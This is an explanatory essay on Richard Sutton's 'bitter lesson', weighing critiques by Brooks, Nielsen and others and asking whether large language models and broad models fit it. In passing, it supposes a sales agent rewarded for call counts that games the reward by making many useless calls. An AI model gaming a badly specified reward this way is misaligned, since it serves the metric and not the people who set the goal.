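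In the 2012 ImageNet competition, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. AlexNet, a convolutional network from the University of Toronto, learned its features from the images. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. Training AlexNet took five to six days on two graphics processors made for video games.

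AlexNet's architecture still used the human knowledge that a pattern means much the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. Its first layer applies the same 96 small pattern detectors across the whole image, so it has only about 35,000 weights. If every output of that layer had its own weight for every input, the layer would need about 44 billion. Sharing weights this way, called convolution, reduced the number by a factor of more than a million, and without it nobody could have trained the network in 2012.

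| System | What people built in | What it learned or searched | What one trained system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (1976) | Grammar, pronunciations | Searched a network of possible sentences | Understood speech within a vocabulary of about 1,000 words |
| Deep Blue (1997) | About 8,000 evaluation features, chess chips | Searched up to 200 million positions a second | Played chess |
| AlexNet (2012) | Convolution | Learned visual features from labelled photographs | Sorted photographs into 1,000 categories |
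| AlphaGo (2016) | Rules, input features | Learned from human games and self-play, and searched | Played Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Rules, board encoding, convolution | Learned from self-play, and searched | Played one of three games |
| MuZero (2019) | Input encoding, convolution | Learned a model of the game, and searched in it | Played one board game or one Atari game |
| Stockfish 12 (2020) | Search rules, input encoding, some evaluation | Learned most of its evaluation, and searched | Played chess |

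No broad model competed against a narrow one in any of these contests, so the results can't show whether one broad model will replace narrow ones.

### Human effort in architecture and data

Rodney Brooks's *A Better Lesson*, the best-known reply to Sutton, appeared a week after Sutton's essay, and its first example is convolution. Brooks, a roboticist, argued that human ingenuity had moved into designing convolutional networks, which can recognise an object anywhere in the frame, and into assembling and labelling huge training sets. In his view, people who put what they want the system to learn into the labels are building in knowledge just as much as if they wrote it by hand.

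Architecture matters to the bitter lesson because Sutton wants researchers to build in only procedures that can discover things. In 2020 Google researchers introduced the Vision Transformer, which allows a test of this advice. It cuts an image into patches and processes them with a transformer, a design originally developed for language, and has much less built-in knowledge of images than a convolutional network. Convolutional networks did better when both were trained on about 1.3 million images, but with 300 million the transformer overtook them and needed less compute to reach the same accuracy.

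That is the crossover Sutton would predict, and it counts against Nielsen's remark that the more generic approaches to images "seem like stunts". But in 2023 DeepMind researchers trained convolutional networks at a comparable scale and found they performed about as well as transformers. Convolution was unnecessary with enough data and compute, but it didn't hurt performance.

A commenter on Brooks's post suggests that knowledge lasts when it rules out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones. The assumption that a cat is still a cat on the left of the picture meets this test almost perfectly. Hand-written chess advice usually fails it, because good players often break such rules.

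Nielsen reports a similar argument from the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who told him that some problems are almost hopeless for standard deep learning but become manageable once people build in the relevant symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind added that the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge "is weak or hard to express mathematically". This limit seems sensible but not permanent, since AlphaFold 3 dropped much of the geometric structure built into AlphaFold 2 and learned to handle rotated molecules from randomly rotated examples.

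Brooks's point about data is weaker as an objection to Sutton. The people who labelled ImageNet's photographs could recognise a dog but could not have written down how they did it. The main obstacle for hand-built vision was that nobody knew how to turn such judgements into rules, and labels let a system learn from the judgements directly. Brooks is still right that the labels took a great deal of human work, and AlexNet depended on that work as well as on compute.

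His example of a built-in ability that networks lack is colour constancy, the human ability to see a stop sign as red in almost any light. He mentions a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. But researchers had calculated where to put the tape to fool the network, so the mistake is little evidence of how networks perform in ordinary lighting.

Brooks also objects that training has become too expensive for universities and uses too much power, and that Moore's law is slowing. Sutton's main premise is that compute keeps getting cheaper, and the recent figures for chip performance per dollar show that it still is. The expense is a real objection to relying on large-scale learning, but a method can be poor value for a university and still produce the strongest system.

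Nielsen also objects that Sutton picked his examples from problems where hand-written solutions had struggled. Nobody trains a neural network to be a pocket calculator or an operating system, and human mathematical insight has contributed more than faster hardware to factoring large whole numbers. Nielsen anticipates the reply that Sutton was writing about AI research, and says it avoids the objection by definition, since people tend to call a problem "AI" only when conventional programming fails at it. The objection doesn't weaken the lesson for perception and games, but anyone who wants to apply it to a new field first has to check whether people already know an exact method.

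### Slow feedback

Search and self-play can use more compute only if the system quickly finds out whether it succeeded. A chess program can check for checkmate in far less than a second, while a chemist may wait a week for a result. Even at an hour each, a million checks done one after another would take 114 years. In *The FIL Hypothesis*, Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026) argue that this delay, which they call the feedback information loop, sets a fundamental limit on purely data-driven methods.

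Their reasoning is easy to put in numbers. If each check takes time $\tau$, the total time is $B$, and $k$ checks can run at once, a system can test $M = kB/\tau$ candidates. If each candidate has a probability $p$ of being good enough, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^M.$$

Suppose one candidate in a thousand works and a system has a week to find one. If each check takes a minute, the system can test 10,080 candidates and will almost certainly succeed. If each check takes an hour, it can test only 168, and its chance of success falls to about 15%. If expert knowledge raises the share of working candidates to one in fifty, the chance rises to 97%, even with one-hour checks.

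Rozanov and colleagues tested the value of such knowledge on KernelBench, a set of tasks in which a language model writes code for graphics processors. Checking an answer takes minutes because the code has to compile, run, give correct results and be faster than a standard version. In the baseline, a model revised its code over several rounds of feedback. In the other condition, it also received advice written for the stage where it had failed, following the order in which a human programmer would fix problems.

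The advice helped all six models in the main comparison. The share of correct programs rose from 21% to 33% for gpt-oss-120b, the strongest of them, and from 9% to 20% for DeepSeek V3.1. But the purpose of the task was to write programs that ran faster than the standard version, and the advice made little difference to whether they did.

Another comparison in the same paper weakens the case for a fundamental limit. Expert advice raised the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B from 2% correct to 12%. A version of the model with extra training on code scored 22% without the advice and 23% with it. The extra training helped more than the advice did and left the advice little to add, which matches Sutton's pattern. The experiment also didn't vary the length of the delay, so it can't show that human knowledge becomes more valuable as feedback slows down.

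The hypothesis still bears on the lesson about methods. Sutton assumes that cheaper computation leads to more learning, but that assumption fails when the bottleneck is a chemical reaction. There are ways round this, as $k$ in the formula suggests. A laboratory that could run a thousand one-hour experiments at once would finish a million in about six weeks, if it could afford them. People can also run the slow experiments in advance. Rozanov and colleagues count protein folding as a task with fast feedback because a program can compare its prediction with a known structure in under a second. Experimenters had already spent decades establishing those structures.

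### Better algorithms

Another difficulty is that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, according to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) writes that this total includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text.

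Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the successive models Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning. The companies measured text prediction on different data, so comparisons between them mean little.

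Sutton's claim is about which methods benefit from compute, not about whether the biggest computer always wins. Kaplan's claim would refute the bitter lesson if it were about the biggest computer, and so would AlphaGo Zero, which beat its predecessor while playing on a twelfth as many chips. DeepMind found that a newer type of network raised AlphaGo Zero's strength by about 600 Elo points, enough to score 97% against the older version. A better network or a better way to use rewards is an improvement in a general method, and it doesn't require anyone to write down knowledge of chess or law.

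Better algorithms and more compute are also hard to separate. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older type of network for language, grows with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations follow this pattern and help little, or even hurt, in small training runs. In his invented example, a mixture-of-experts design multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger, so a researcher who tried it only on the small run might well discard it.

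Finding better algorithms takes compute as well, because researchers have to test their ideas. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, a company that doubled its research compute without hiring anyone would progress about 37% faster.

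Part of Kaplan's claim could still be a problem for Sutton. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines algorithmic progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, whether through better algorithms or better data. A better learning rule would count, and so would a thousand solutions written by expert mathematicians. Sutton recommends improving the learning rule, but the solutions are the kind of human contribution that Brooks said people overlook. Kaplan's figures don't show how much of the progress came from each.

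## The argument that one broad model will absorb narrow tasks

The prediction that one broad model will take over narrow tasks needs several premises besides the bitter lesson. Its supporters rarely set them all out together, but most versions of the argument rely on some or all of these five:

1. General methods overtake methods built on domain knowledge as compute grows.
2. Choosing a task, collecting data for it and writing a reward for it also put human knowledge into a system. Learning will therefore displace these too, and the boundaries between tasks will disappear.
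3. Broad data let a learner use more compute than any single task can absorb.
4. Training on many tasks improves performance on each of them.
5. One model spreads its cost over many uses.

If all five premises hold, a broad model will eventually perform each task at least as well as a narrow one and cost less to provide, so there will be little reason to keep the narrow models. Premises 2 and 3 are reasons to expect scaling to produce broad models, and premises 4 and 5 are reasons to expect broad models to win on quality and price.

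### From methods to models

Some writers skip the extra premises by writing "models" where Sutton wrote "methods". The Gato paper, for example, cites him for the success of "generic models". Yet Reed and colleagues later draw the relevant distinction between one architecture that serves many tasks and "one single neural network with the same weights for all tasks". They note that the best reinforcement learning methods for board games use different weights for each task.

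Gato learned simulated control tasks from data generated by specialist agents, and those agents still outperformed it on Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human at 44 games, while Gato did so at 23. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato might do better, because they kept this one small enough to control a robot in real time.

Insight Partners' *The jagged frontier of generative AI* (2026), an investment firm's summary of a talk by the management professor Ethan Mollick, makes the same substitution. It presents the bitter lesson as a warning that a handcrafted solution will be "destroyed by a general-purpose model trained at scale". Its example is AlphaZero, whose chess network could only play chess. The phrase "general-purpose model" is the firm's wording. Mollick himself wrote of "more general-purpose techniques", which is much closer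 to Sutton, in *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* (2025), an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing. An article on the economics site Econlib also keeps to Sutton's subject, describing his argument as one about "the scalability of methods".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does claim that breadth matters. In Patel's interview *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026), he describes a document he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and calls its thesis "basically the same" as the bitter lesson. It lists about seven things that matter, including compute, the quantity of data, the length of training and an objective that keeps working at scale. It also requires the data to have "a broad distribution". Sutton's essay contains no such requirement, and AlphaZero, which trained on data from one game at a time, would not have met it. Sutton himself hopes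 for agents that learn continually from their own experience, and he discussed his new company's plan to build them on Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

Amodei's evidence comes from OpenAI's early language models. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of literary text and did not generalise well to other kinds, while GPT-2 was trained on a broad collection of web pages and generalised well. But GPT-2 also had more than ten times as many weights, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from breadth.

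The history of chess, Go, speech and vision supports premise 1 fairly well, except for problems with a known exact solution or very slow feedback. Drew Breunig's *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) offers Stockfish as a counterexample, because it overtook Leela with a network hundreds of times smaller. But Stockfish's network was also learned, so the example counts against always building the biggest model more than against premise 1.

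### Whether choosing a task counts as domain knowledge

OpenAI's GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), makes a good case for premise 2. Radford and colleagues described the systems of the time as "narrow experts" and wanted "competent generalists" that would not need a hand-labelled dataset for every task. One way to build a generalist was to train a single model on many such datasets, but the two most ambitious attempts had used only 10 and 17. Radford and colleagues reasoned that each dataset counts as a single example for a system learning to handle tasks in general. Learning systems usually need hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well, so people might have to build that many datasets, each with its own objective.

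The reasoning resembles Sutton's complaint about hand-written rules, because in both cases progress depends on how much people can write. Radford and colleagues instead used text that people had already written for other reasons. For example, a model that learns to predict web pages that quote a French sentence and then explain it in English will pick up some translation. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100, matching or beating three of four earlier systems without using any of the test's 127,000 training examples.

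In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many weights as GPT-2. They also argued that a model can exploit accidental patterns more easily the more flexible it is and the narrower its training data. For example, if nearly all the long film reviews in a dataset happened to be favourable, a model could do well by measuring length and learn little about praise. With some worked examples in its input and no further training, GPT-3 scored 85 on CoQA and 71.2% on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test. The TriviaQA score was the best at the time among models that answered without looking anything up, including fine-tuned ones. GPT-3 still struggled with several other tests of reading and inference.

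A supporter of broad models can also accept Brooks's objection about labels and base a forecast on it. If labels and task choices are human knowledge, the bitter lesson implies that learning will replace them too.

The forecast works only if choosing a task is the kind of knowledge Sutton had in mind, and mostly it isn't. He described built-in knowledge that helps at first and later holds a system back. Advice such as "keep your king safe" fits this pattern, because a strong enough program learns when to ignore it. The rule that checkmate wins, which defines the task, doesn't fit, because without it a program has nothing to learn, however much compute it has.

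People can also use their judgement to collect data without drawing on knowledge of any task. To build GPT-2's training set, Radford and colleagues took web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, provided the link had a score of at least three. The votes indicated that people found a page interesting or funny, and included no instructions for translating. Radford and colleagues did not choose documents that resembled a particular test, as an earlier team had, because they did not want to make assumptions about future tasks.

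Much of the data that AI companies now buy for reinforcement learning is closer to domain knowledge. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that companies hire finance professionals, doctors and lawyers to design tasks, write reference solutions and specify rewards. It also reports that people still write most of the marking guides. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI, and one founder told them that domain knowledge and expert prompting matter more than machine-learning skills for creating tasks.

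Whether a reward contains domain knowledge depends on what it rewards. For a tax return, a reward for the correct total specifies only the goal, while a marking guide that gives points for each step an accountant would take also specifies the method. Learning may well make rewards for each step unnecessary, so premise 2 is partly right. But the boundary around the task would remain, because a reward for the correct total still treats a tax return as a separate task.

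People may eventually write fewer of the tasks too. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated process that starts with about 450,000 changes programmers proposed to public software projects. It keeps changes that came with tests, has a language model write the installation instructions, and checks that at least one test fails before the change and passes after it. This produces 21,336 programming tasks. Compute has replaced some of the work of making tasks, as premise 2 predicts, but the process relies on tests programmers had already written, and everything it produces is still a programming task.

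### Goals and instructions

More compute helps a system reach a goal but doesn't determine what the goal is. AlphaZero learned its own openings and strategy, but DeepMind supplied the rules and the definition of a win. Training its chess network for longer would never have taught it to play shogi. If somebody has to choose the goal, the boundaries between tasks seem to remain however much compute increases.

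Supporters of broad models can reply that a person can choose the goal when using the model, so developers don't have to fix it during training. Radford and colleagues express this as a change in what the model learns. A narrow model learns

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}),$$

the probability of each possible output given the input. A broad model has to learn

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task}).$$

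Given the sentence "The bank closed early", a model trained only to translate into French will translate it. A broad model could instead correct it, summarise it or continue the story, so the user has to specify the task. People can describe tasks in words, so the description can be part of the input. Brown and colleagues call this using the text input as "a form of task specification".

This reply refutes the claim that each goal needs its own model. A user can now specify in one sentence a task that used to require thousands of labelled examples. But the user still has to know what they want and say it clearly. Brown and colleagues point out that a request for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash leaves the format and contents open. Examples can make a request clearer, and GPT-3's score on TriviaQA rose from 64.3% with only an instruction to 71.2% with several examples.

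The reply is weaker for tasks that need very high skill. Clearly asking a language model to play chess better than Stockfish doesn't make it a stronger player. If the model isn't already good enough, somebody has to train it further or give it a way to search, and reinforcement learning for chess needs games and a reward for winning them. Instructions let people choose among the skills a model already has, so developers still have to decide which skills are worth training.

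Amodei thinks developers need to make fewer of these decisions than it seems. He told Patel that when Anthropic builds tasks for reinforcement learning, it aims to train on enough different things that the model generalises to the rest. It doesn't try to cover every skill, just as it doesn't try to show a language model every possible combination of words. If this works well, the exact choice of tasks matters less. But one founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks, which are easy to create, don't transfer as well to other abilities.

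### Mollick's extension to organisations

Mollick's essay applies the argument to companies. Many run on unwritten rules and processes that nobody designed, which organisation theorists call the garbage can model. The usual way to automate them is to map how the company works and build a tool for each process. Mollick suggests that the bitter lesson may make this unnecessary, because managers could "define success and let AI navigate the mess".

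Mollick compares two AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The developers of Manus wrote hundreds of lines of detailed instructions, including how to make a to-do list. He says OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent by reinforcement learning on final results, such as whether a spreadsheet was good, and let the model find its own way of working. He asked both to chart the ratings of the best human and computer chess players. ChatGPT agent used more credible sources, and its Excel version worked, while Manus's contained errors. Mollick didn't know which agent was better overall, but he expected ChatGPT agent to improve faster because it needed only more chips and examples.

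Mollick compared Manus with ChatGPT agent on a single request, which is little evidence. Both are broad systems that run on large language models. The comparison is between written instructions and training on results, so it supports at most the claim about methods. To test whether broad models will absorb narrow tasks, Mollick would have had to compare ChatGPT agent with a system trained only to make charts.

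His proposal also depends on managers being able to define success. Breunig objects that the fields in Sutton's essay have goals that are easy to measure, while most organisations he has encountered find it very hard to state theirs. A company that rewarded a sales agent for the number of calls it made would probably get many useless calls. Chess doesn't have this problem, because any legal checkmate counts as a win. Mollick leaves open whether organisations are enough like chess for the lesson to apply. In the talk that Insight Partners summarised, he said that businesses are at risk if customers care only about the output, and have more hope if customers also value the process, such as the conversations that go into a report.

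### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about GPT-3, offers a reason to believe premise 3. The strong version of the hypothesis is that once people have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will appear "as the easiest way to optimize for all the tasks & data". In the weak version, which Branwen attributed to DeepMind at the time, every part of an intelligent system can scale, but researchers still have to invent the parts one at a time. Someone who accepts the bitter lesson could hold either version, but only the strong one points directly to a single model trained on everything.

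Branwen's version of the lesson is "the harder and bigger, the better". He argues that neural networks learn shortcuts unless the data are varied enough to make shortcuts fail. For example, there are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another. If the training text contains only a few hundred of these sums, the easiest way for a network to predict the answers is to memorise them. As the number of sums grows, memorising them takes up more of the network, until learning to add is easier. Branwen expects the same pressure across many subjects to produce general skills, including the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples.

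A model can also keep learning from text long after it becomes fluent. Branwen estimates that a model's sentences start to sound human when its prediction error falls to one or two bits per character, while people achieve about 0.7. A model that always used the right pronoun for a character called Janelle, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", would reduce its error by less than 0.02 bits per character. The remaining errors are rare, but many of them involve reasoning or knowledge of the world. Branwen admits that this argument used to feel "too much like a magic trick" to him, since it might have required more text than exists, but GPT-3's results persuaded him.

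Dataset sizes support premise 3 for tasks like those GPT-2 and GPT-3 attempted. A dataset of 100,000 examples with 300 words each contains 30 million words. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, which contained roughly 7 billion words, over 200 times as many. Even the largest version of the model was still improving when its training stopped.

For Go, however, premise 3 looks doubtful. Branwen notes that GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took only about twice as much compute to train as AlphaGo Zero, which played a single board game (3,640 petaflop/s-days against an estimated 1,860). A petaflop/s-day is a day of calculation at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

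The likely reason is that self-play becomes harder as the player improves. AlphaGo Zero always faced an opponent about as strong as itself, so it could keep learning from wins and losses. Most tasks have a fixed difficulty. A language model in training usually attempts each task many times and learns from the difference between its better and worse attempts, so it learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in every 64 or 128 attempts, and one interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. After that, developers need new tasks to make good use of more compute.

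Breadth is one way to get new tasks, but it creates a problem for premise 2. GPT-3 could learn from broad data that people had already written on the internet. Kourabi and Patel point out that reinforcement learning has no equivalent collection yet, so people have to build most of its tasks from scratch. Barber and Denain report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and an estimate from the company Mechanize that training uses about $2,400 of compute on each one. On those figures, making a task costs between a twelfth and five sixths as much as training on it. Unless automated methods take over task-building, a developer who wants broader training has to pay for more of the human work that should disappear if premise 2 is right.

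Even where broad data do absorb more compute, premise 3 supports the broad model only if premise 4 is also true, which experiments on transfer would have to test. Premise 5 depends on what models of different sizes cost to train and run. The bitter lesson supplies only premise 1, so the conclusion about broad models needs separate evidence for the other four.

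## Whether large language models are an instance of the lesson

Large language models are the main evidence people offer that scaling leads to broad models, but Sutton doubts that they follow his lesson. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models are a way to use massive computation, at least up to the limits of the internet, and also a way to put in a great deal of human knowledge. He said they were in some ways "a classic case of the bitter lesson", by which he meant an example of the approach that loses out. Adding human knowledge improves them, which feels good, but he expects systems that learn from experience to perform much better and scale further.

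In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that language models are a positive example of the lesson because learning from the internet allowed an enormous increase in useful computation. He said they may also turn out to be a negative example, because the internet is finite and the world is far bigger than anything people have stored on it.

A formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 makes this limit more precise. It gives a language model's average error in predicting text as

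$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the amount of training text, $E$ is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are positive constants. A company with more compute can keep increasing $N$, which shrinks the second term. But if it has run out of text, $D$ stops growing and the third term stays where it is. Going over the same text again helps for a few passes and then adds little.

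Sutton also objects to what language models learn. He uses "experience" to mean acting and seeing what happens, whereas a language model learns what a person wrote in a given situation. He told Patel that such a model has no goal, so nothing makes one reply better than another. Patel countered that models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which surely involved the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that a system can have a goal when it looks for a proof, but he thinks mathematics is a special case because a system can compute the consequences of assumptions, while it has to learn how the physical world behaves.

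### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, place this disagreement in a short history of the field. (David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero.) In what they call the era of simulation, reinforcement learning mastered board games, video games and other closed problems with precise rewards, but did not extend to open-ended ones. Training on human data then made a wider range of tasks possible, because people have written about a huge variety of them. Researchers largely gave up learning from experience to gain this breadth, and the resulting systems lost AlphaZero's ability to discover things people didn't know. Silver and Sutton expect a coming era of experience to combine this ability with breadth.

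The main example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. This is good evidence that the data a system gets from experience can exceed the data people give it, but poor evidence that a system should do without human data, since AlphaProof began with some.

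Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from consequences. A system rewarded by an expert's grades for cake recipes can't learn to make a cake whose merits the expert fails to see. It could learn to if the reward came from people who ate the cake and reported whether they liked it, which Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward. People still take part in this kind of reward, so experience and human data are not strict opposites, as Silver and Sutton acknowledge in a footnote.

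Both men have since founded companies to pursue these ideas. Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, according to *Era of Experience* (2026), and Sutton started Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed.

### Text as data and text as knowledge

The simple case for counting language models as an instance of the lesson is that learning from text is still learning. No one has built in domain knowledge in the sense that matters for chess evaluation or handwritten digits. For example, nobody writes the rules of French grammar into the model. It learns to predict French sentences by adjusting its weights, using a procedure that works equally well on Swahili or computer code.

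In his 2019 essay, Sutton counted speech recognition and computer vision as victories for general methods, although both relied on human transcripts and labels. By that standard, a language model that beats hand-written grammars is a clear case of the lesson. Sutton seems to accept this part of the argument. He told Sequoia Capital that language had been a holdout for symbolic methods, and he called the success of neural networks there "an amazing scientific breakthrough".

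Sutton's later standard is stricter because it also asks where the data come from. This is reasonable, since learning from text, unlike self-play, gains little more from compute once the useful text runs out. Language models therefore fit the lesson well in how they replaced earlier methods. Whether they will continue to fit it depends on how far they can go beyond the text.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, reaches a similar view in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He says that researchers at the leading companies ask whether each new idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it benefits from added computation without further work, and that they assume language models are. Karpathy grants Sutton's criticism, because people wrote the training text, people curate the examples for fine-tuning, and engineers tune the mixture of tasks for reinforcement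 learning. He concludes that language models are only "practically" bitter lesson pilled, at least compared with most of what came before.

### Starting from human text

Patel and Sutton agree on more than they appear to in their interview. Both expect most future compute to go into learning from experience, but they disagree about whether a system should learn from human text first.

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, written the following month, Patel argues that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous with each other. He describes predicting the next token as reinforcement learning in which each episode is one token long. The mathematics bears him out, with a qualification. Suppose the next token in the text is $x$, and the model gives it probability $p$. Training on text moves the weights in the direction that most increases $\log p$. Reinforcement learning, with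 a reward of 1 for producing $x$ and 0 for anything else, moves them on average in the direction that most increases $p$ itself. The two are related by

$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p.$$

The reinforcement learning step has the same direction as the step from training on the text, but its size is multiplied by $p$, the probability that the model produces the right token. A model that produces the right token half the time learns half as fast from rewards as from the text, and one that produces it once in a million tries learns a million times more slowly, because it is almost never rewarded.

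Long tasks make the difference much greater. On a problem with 20 steps that all have to be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds about once in 87 attempts, which is within the range that Barber and Denain's interviewees considered usable for training. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts, so in practice it never learns. Training on text can move a model from the second situation to the first.

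In Patel's later interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy describes an early OpenAI project to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Rewards were so rare that the agent could have used vast amounts of compute without making progress. Developers now start with a language model when they train agents for this kind of work.

Sutton takes animals as his model for learning from scratch. He told Patel that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that squirrels don't go to school. Karpathy replies that animals don't start from scratch. A zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, which it could not do if it had to begin by twitching its muscles at random. Evolution has already provided much of that ability. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can train models on text from the internet,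 which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution".

Patel found a weakness in this comparison. The human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution seems to supply a way of learning more than knowledge, and a way of learning is what Sutton wants people to build in. Karpathy answered that training on text both fills the model with facts and produces general abilities, such as picking up a pattern from a few examples. He thinks the facts probably hold models back, because models rely on them too much, and he would like to remove some of them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". Here he concedes something to Sutton, who warned in his essay that human knowledge helps at first and gets in the way later.

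Sutton replied, as in his essay, that starting with human knowledge need not be a mistake, but that in practice people became locked into that approach and lost to methods that scaled better. He added that he was speculating about the psychology.

Go is the best test so far, but the two sides interpret it differently. The self-taught programs beat AlphaGo, but Patel points out that AlphaGo was already superhuman. He infers that with enough scale, human data stops helping much but need not do harm. DeepMind's comparisons don't settle the disagreement, because none includes a version of the newer program that started with human games and then played itself for just as long. Go is also an easy case for learning from scratch, since every game ends with a clear result. Karpathy calls it essentially a harder version of noughts and crosses.

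### Adding one domain at a time

In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, says that the first language models became general by training on public web pages, which cover a wide range of topics. He says that companies have since used most of the open web, and progress has become more piecemeal. To make a model good at one programming language, or at a niche in healthcare or finance, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of data for that domain, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, developers may build many simulated environments in which it practises a narrow set of tasks.

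Some of this work is specialisation, because it directs data and training at one domain. But the company repeats it for dozens of domains and puts the results into the same weights, so the finished model is broad. The work also varies in how much domain knowledge it requires. Removing duplicate documents requires no knowledge of medicine, deciding which medical sources to trust requires some, and designing a reward for each step of a doctor's reasoning requires much more.

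Breadth of this kind takes human work, as the prices of reinforcement learning tasks suggest. A company with ten times as much compute could train for longer on the environments it has, but the extra compute would not give it new ones.

To test this, Javed told Sequoia Capital to imagine that all the engineers at the big AI companies went on holiday, and asked who would then generate the synthetic data (training data that a program produces). He answered that nobody would, because people have to decide which data are good. Sutton called the reliance on synthetic data "a big mistake", arguing that any program that generates it describes a far smaller world than the real one. This claim is too sweeping. A program generated AlphaProof's 100 million proofs, and they were useful because another program could check them. Sutton's objection is much stronger in a field such as nursing, where no program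 can check the answers.

Ng expects progress to continue rapidly even though the work is piecemeal, partly because models do generalise to a limited extent beyond their training. If automated task-building eventually replaced the engineers, that would be a new success for the lesson, one that started with human text.

### Sutton's forecast and the models of 2026

Silver and Sutton were right that learning would shift towards experience. Recent gains have come increasingly from later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, and models trained this way have proved theorems that no person had proved. Silver and Sutton had given new theorems as an example of what existing human data can't contain.

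The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports a related argument he made in June 2026. He said that generative AI can't evaluate its own results, and that when its outputs are good, the credit usually belongs to the material it learned from. This fairly describes a model that only imitates, but the leading models of 2026 also learn from grounded rewards, such as whether a program they wrote worked when they ran it.

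But large language models are evidence against Sutton's advice not to start from human text. All the leading models started from it, and no system that learned without it performs a comparable range of tasks. If starting from human text has made it harder for researchers to change approach, the harm has not yet shown up in results.

Current models also fall short of what Sutton means by experience. Patel, putting Sutton's case as strongly as he can, calls their training environments "human furnished playgrounds". He adds that a language model uses most of its compute to serve users and learns nothing while doing so. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn from a continuous stream of events over months or years.

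The main technical obstacle is that new training tends to damage what a network already knows, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In ordinary training, an example changes each weight $w_i$ by an amount

$$\Delta w_i = -\alpha g_i,$$

where $g_i$ measures how a small change in that weight would affect the error and $\alpha$ is a step size that all the weights share. If $\alpha$ is large enough to learn something from a single event, it is also large enough to disturb weights that store older skills. Sutton's planned design, OaK, gives each weight its own step size $\alpha_i$ and learns the step sizes as well, according to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025). Weights that hold settled knowledge would then barely move. Sutton says forgetting is "totally curable" this way, but he and Javed have yet to show it at the scale of a leading language model.

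Others expect to solve the problem without abandoning language models. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Amodei thinks continual learning may be easier than it seems, and that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Partial solutions already exist. Models can use notes from earlier sessions, and Javed mentions that the programming company Cursor updates its autocomplete model's weights with data from many users. He objects that these updates don't let one person teach their own copy something specific.

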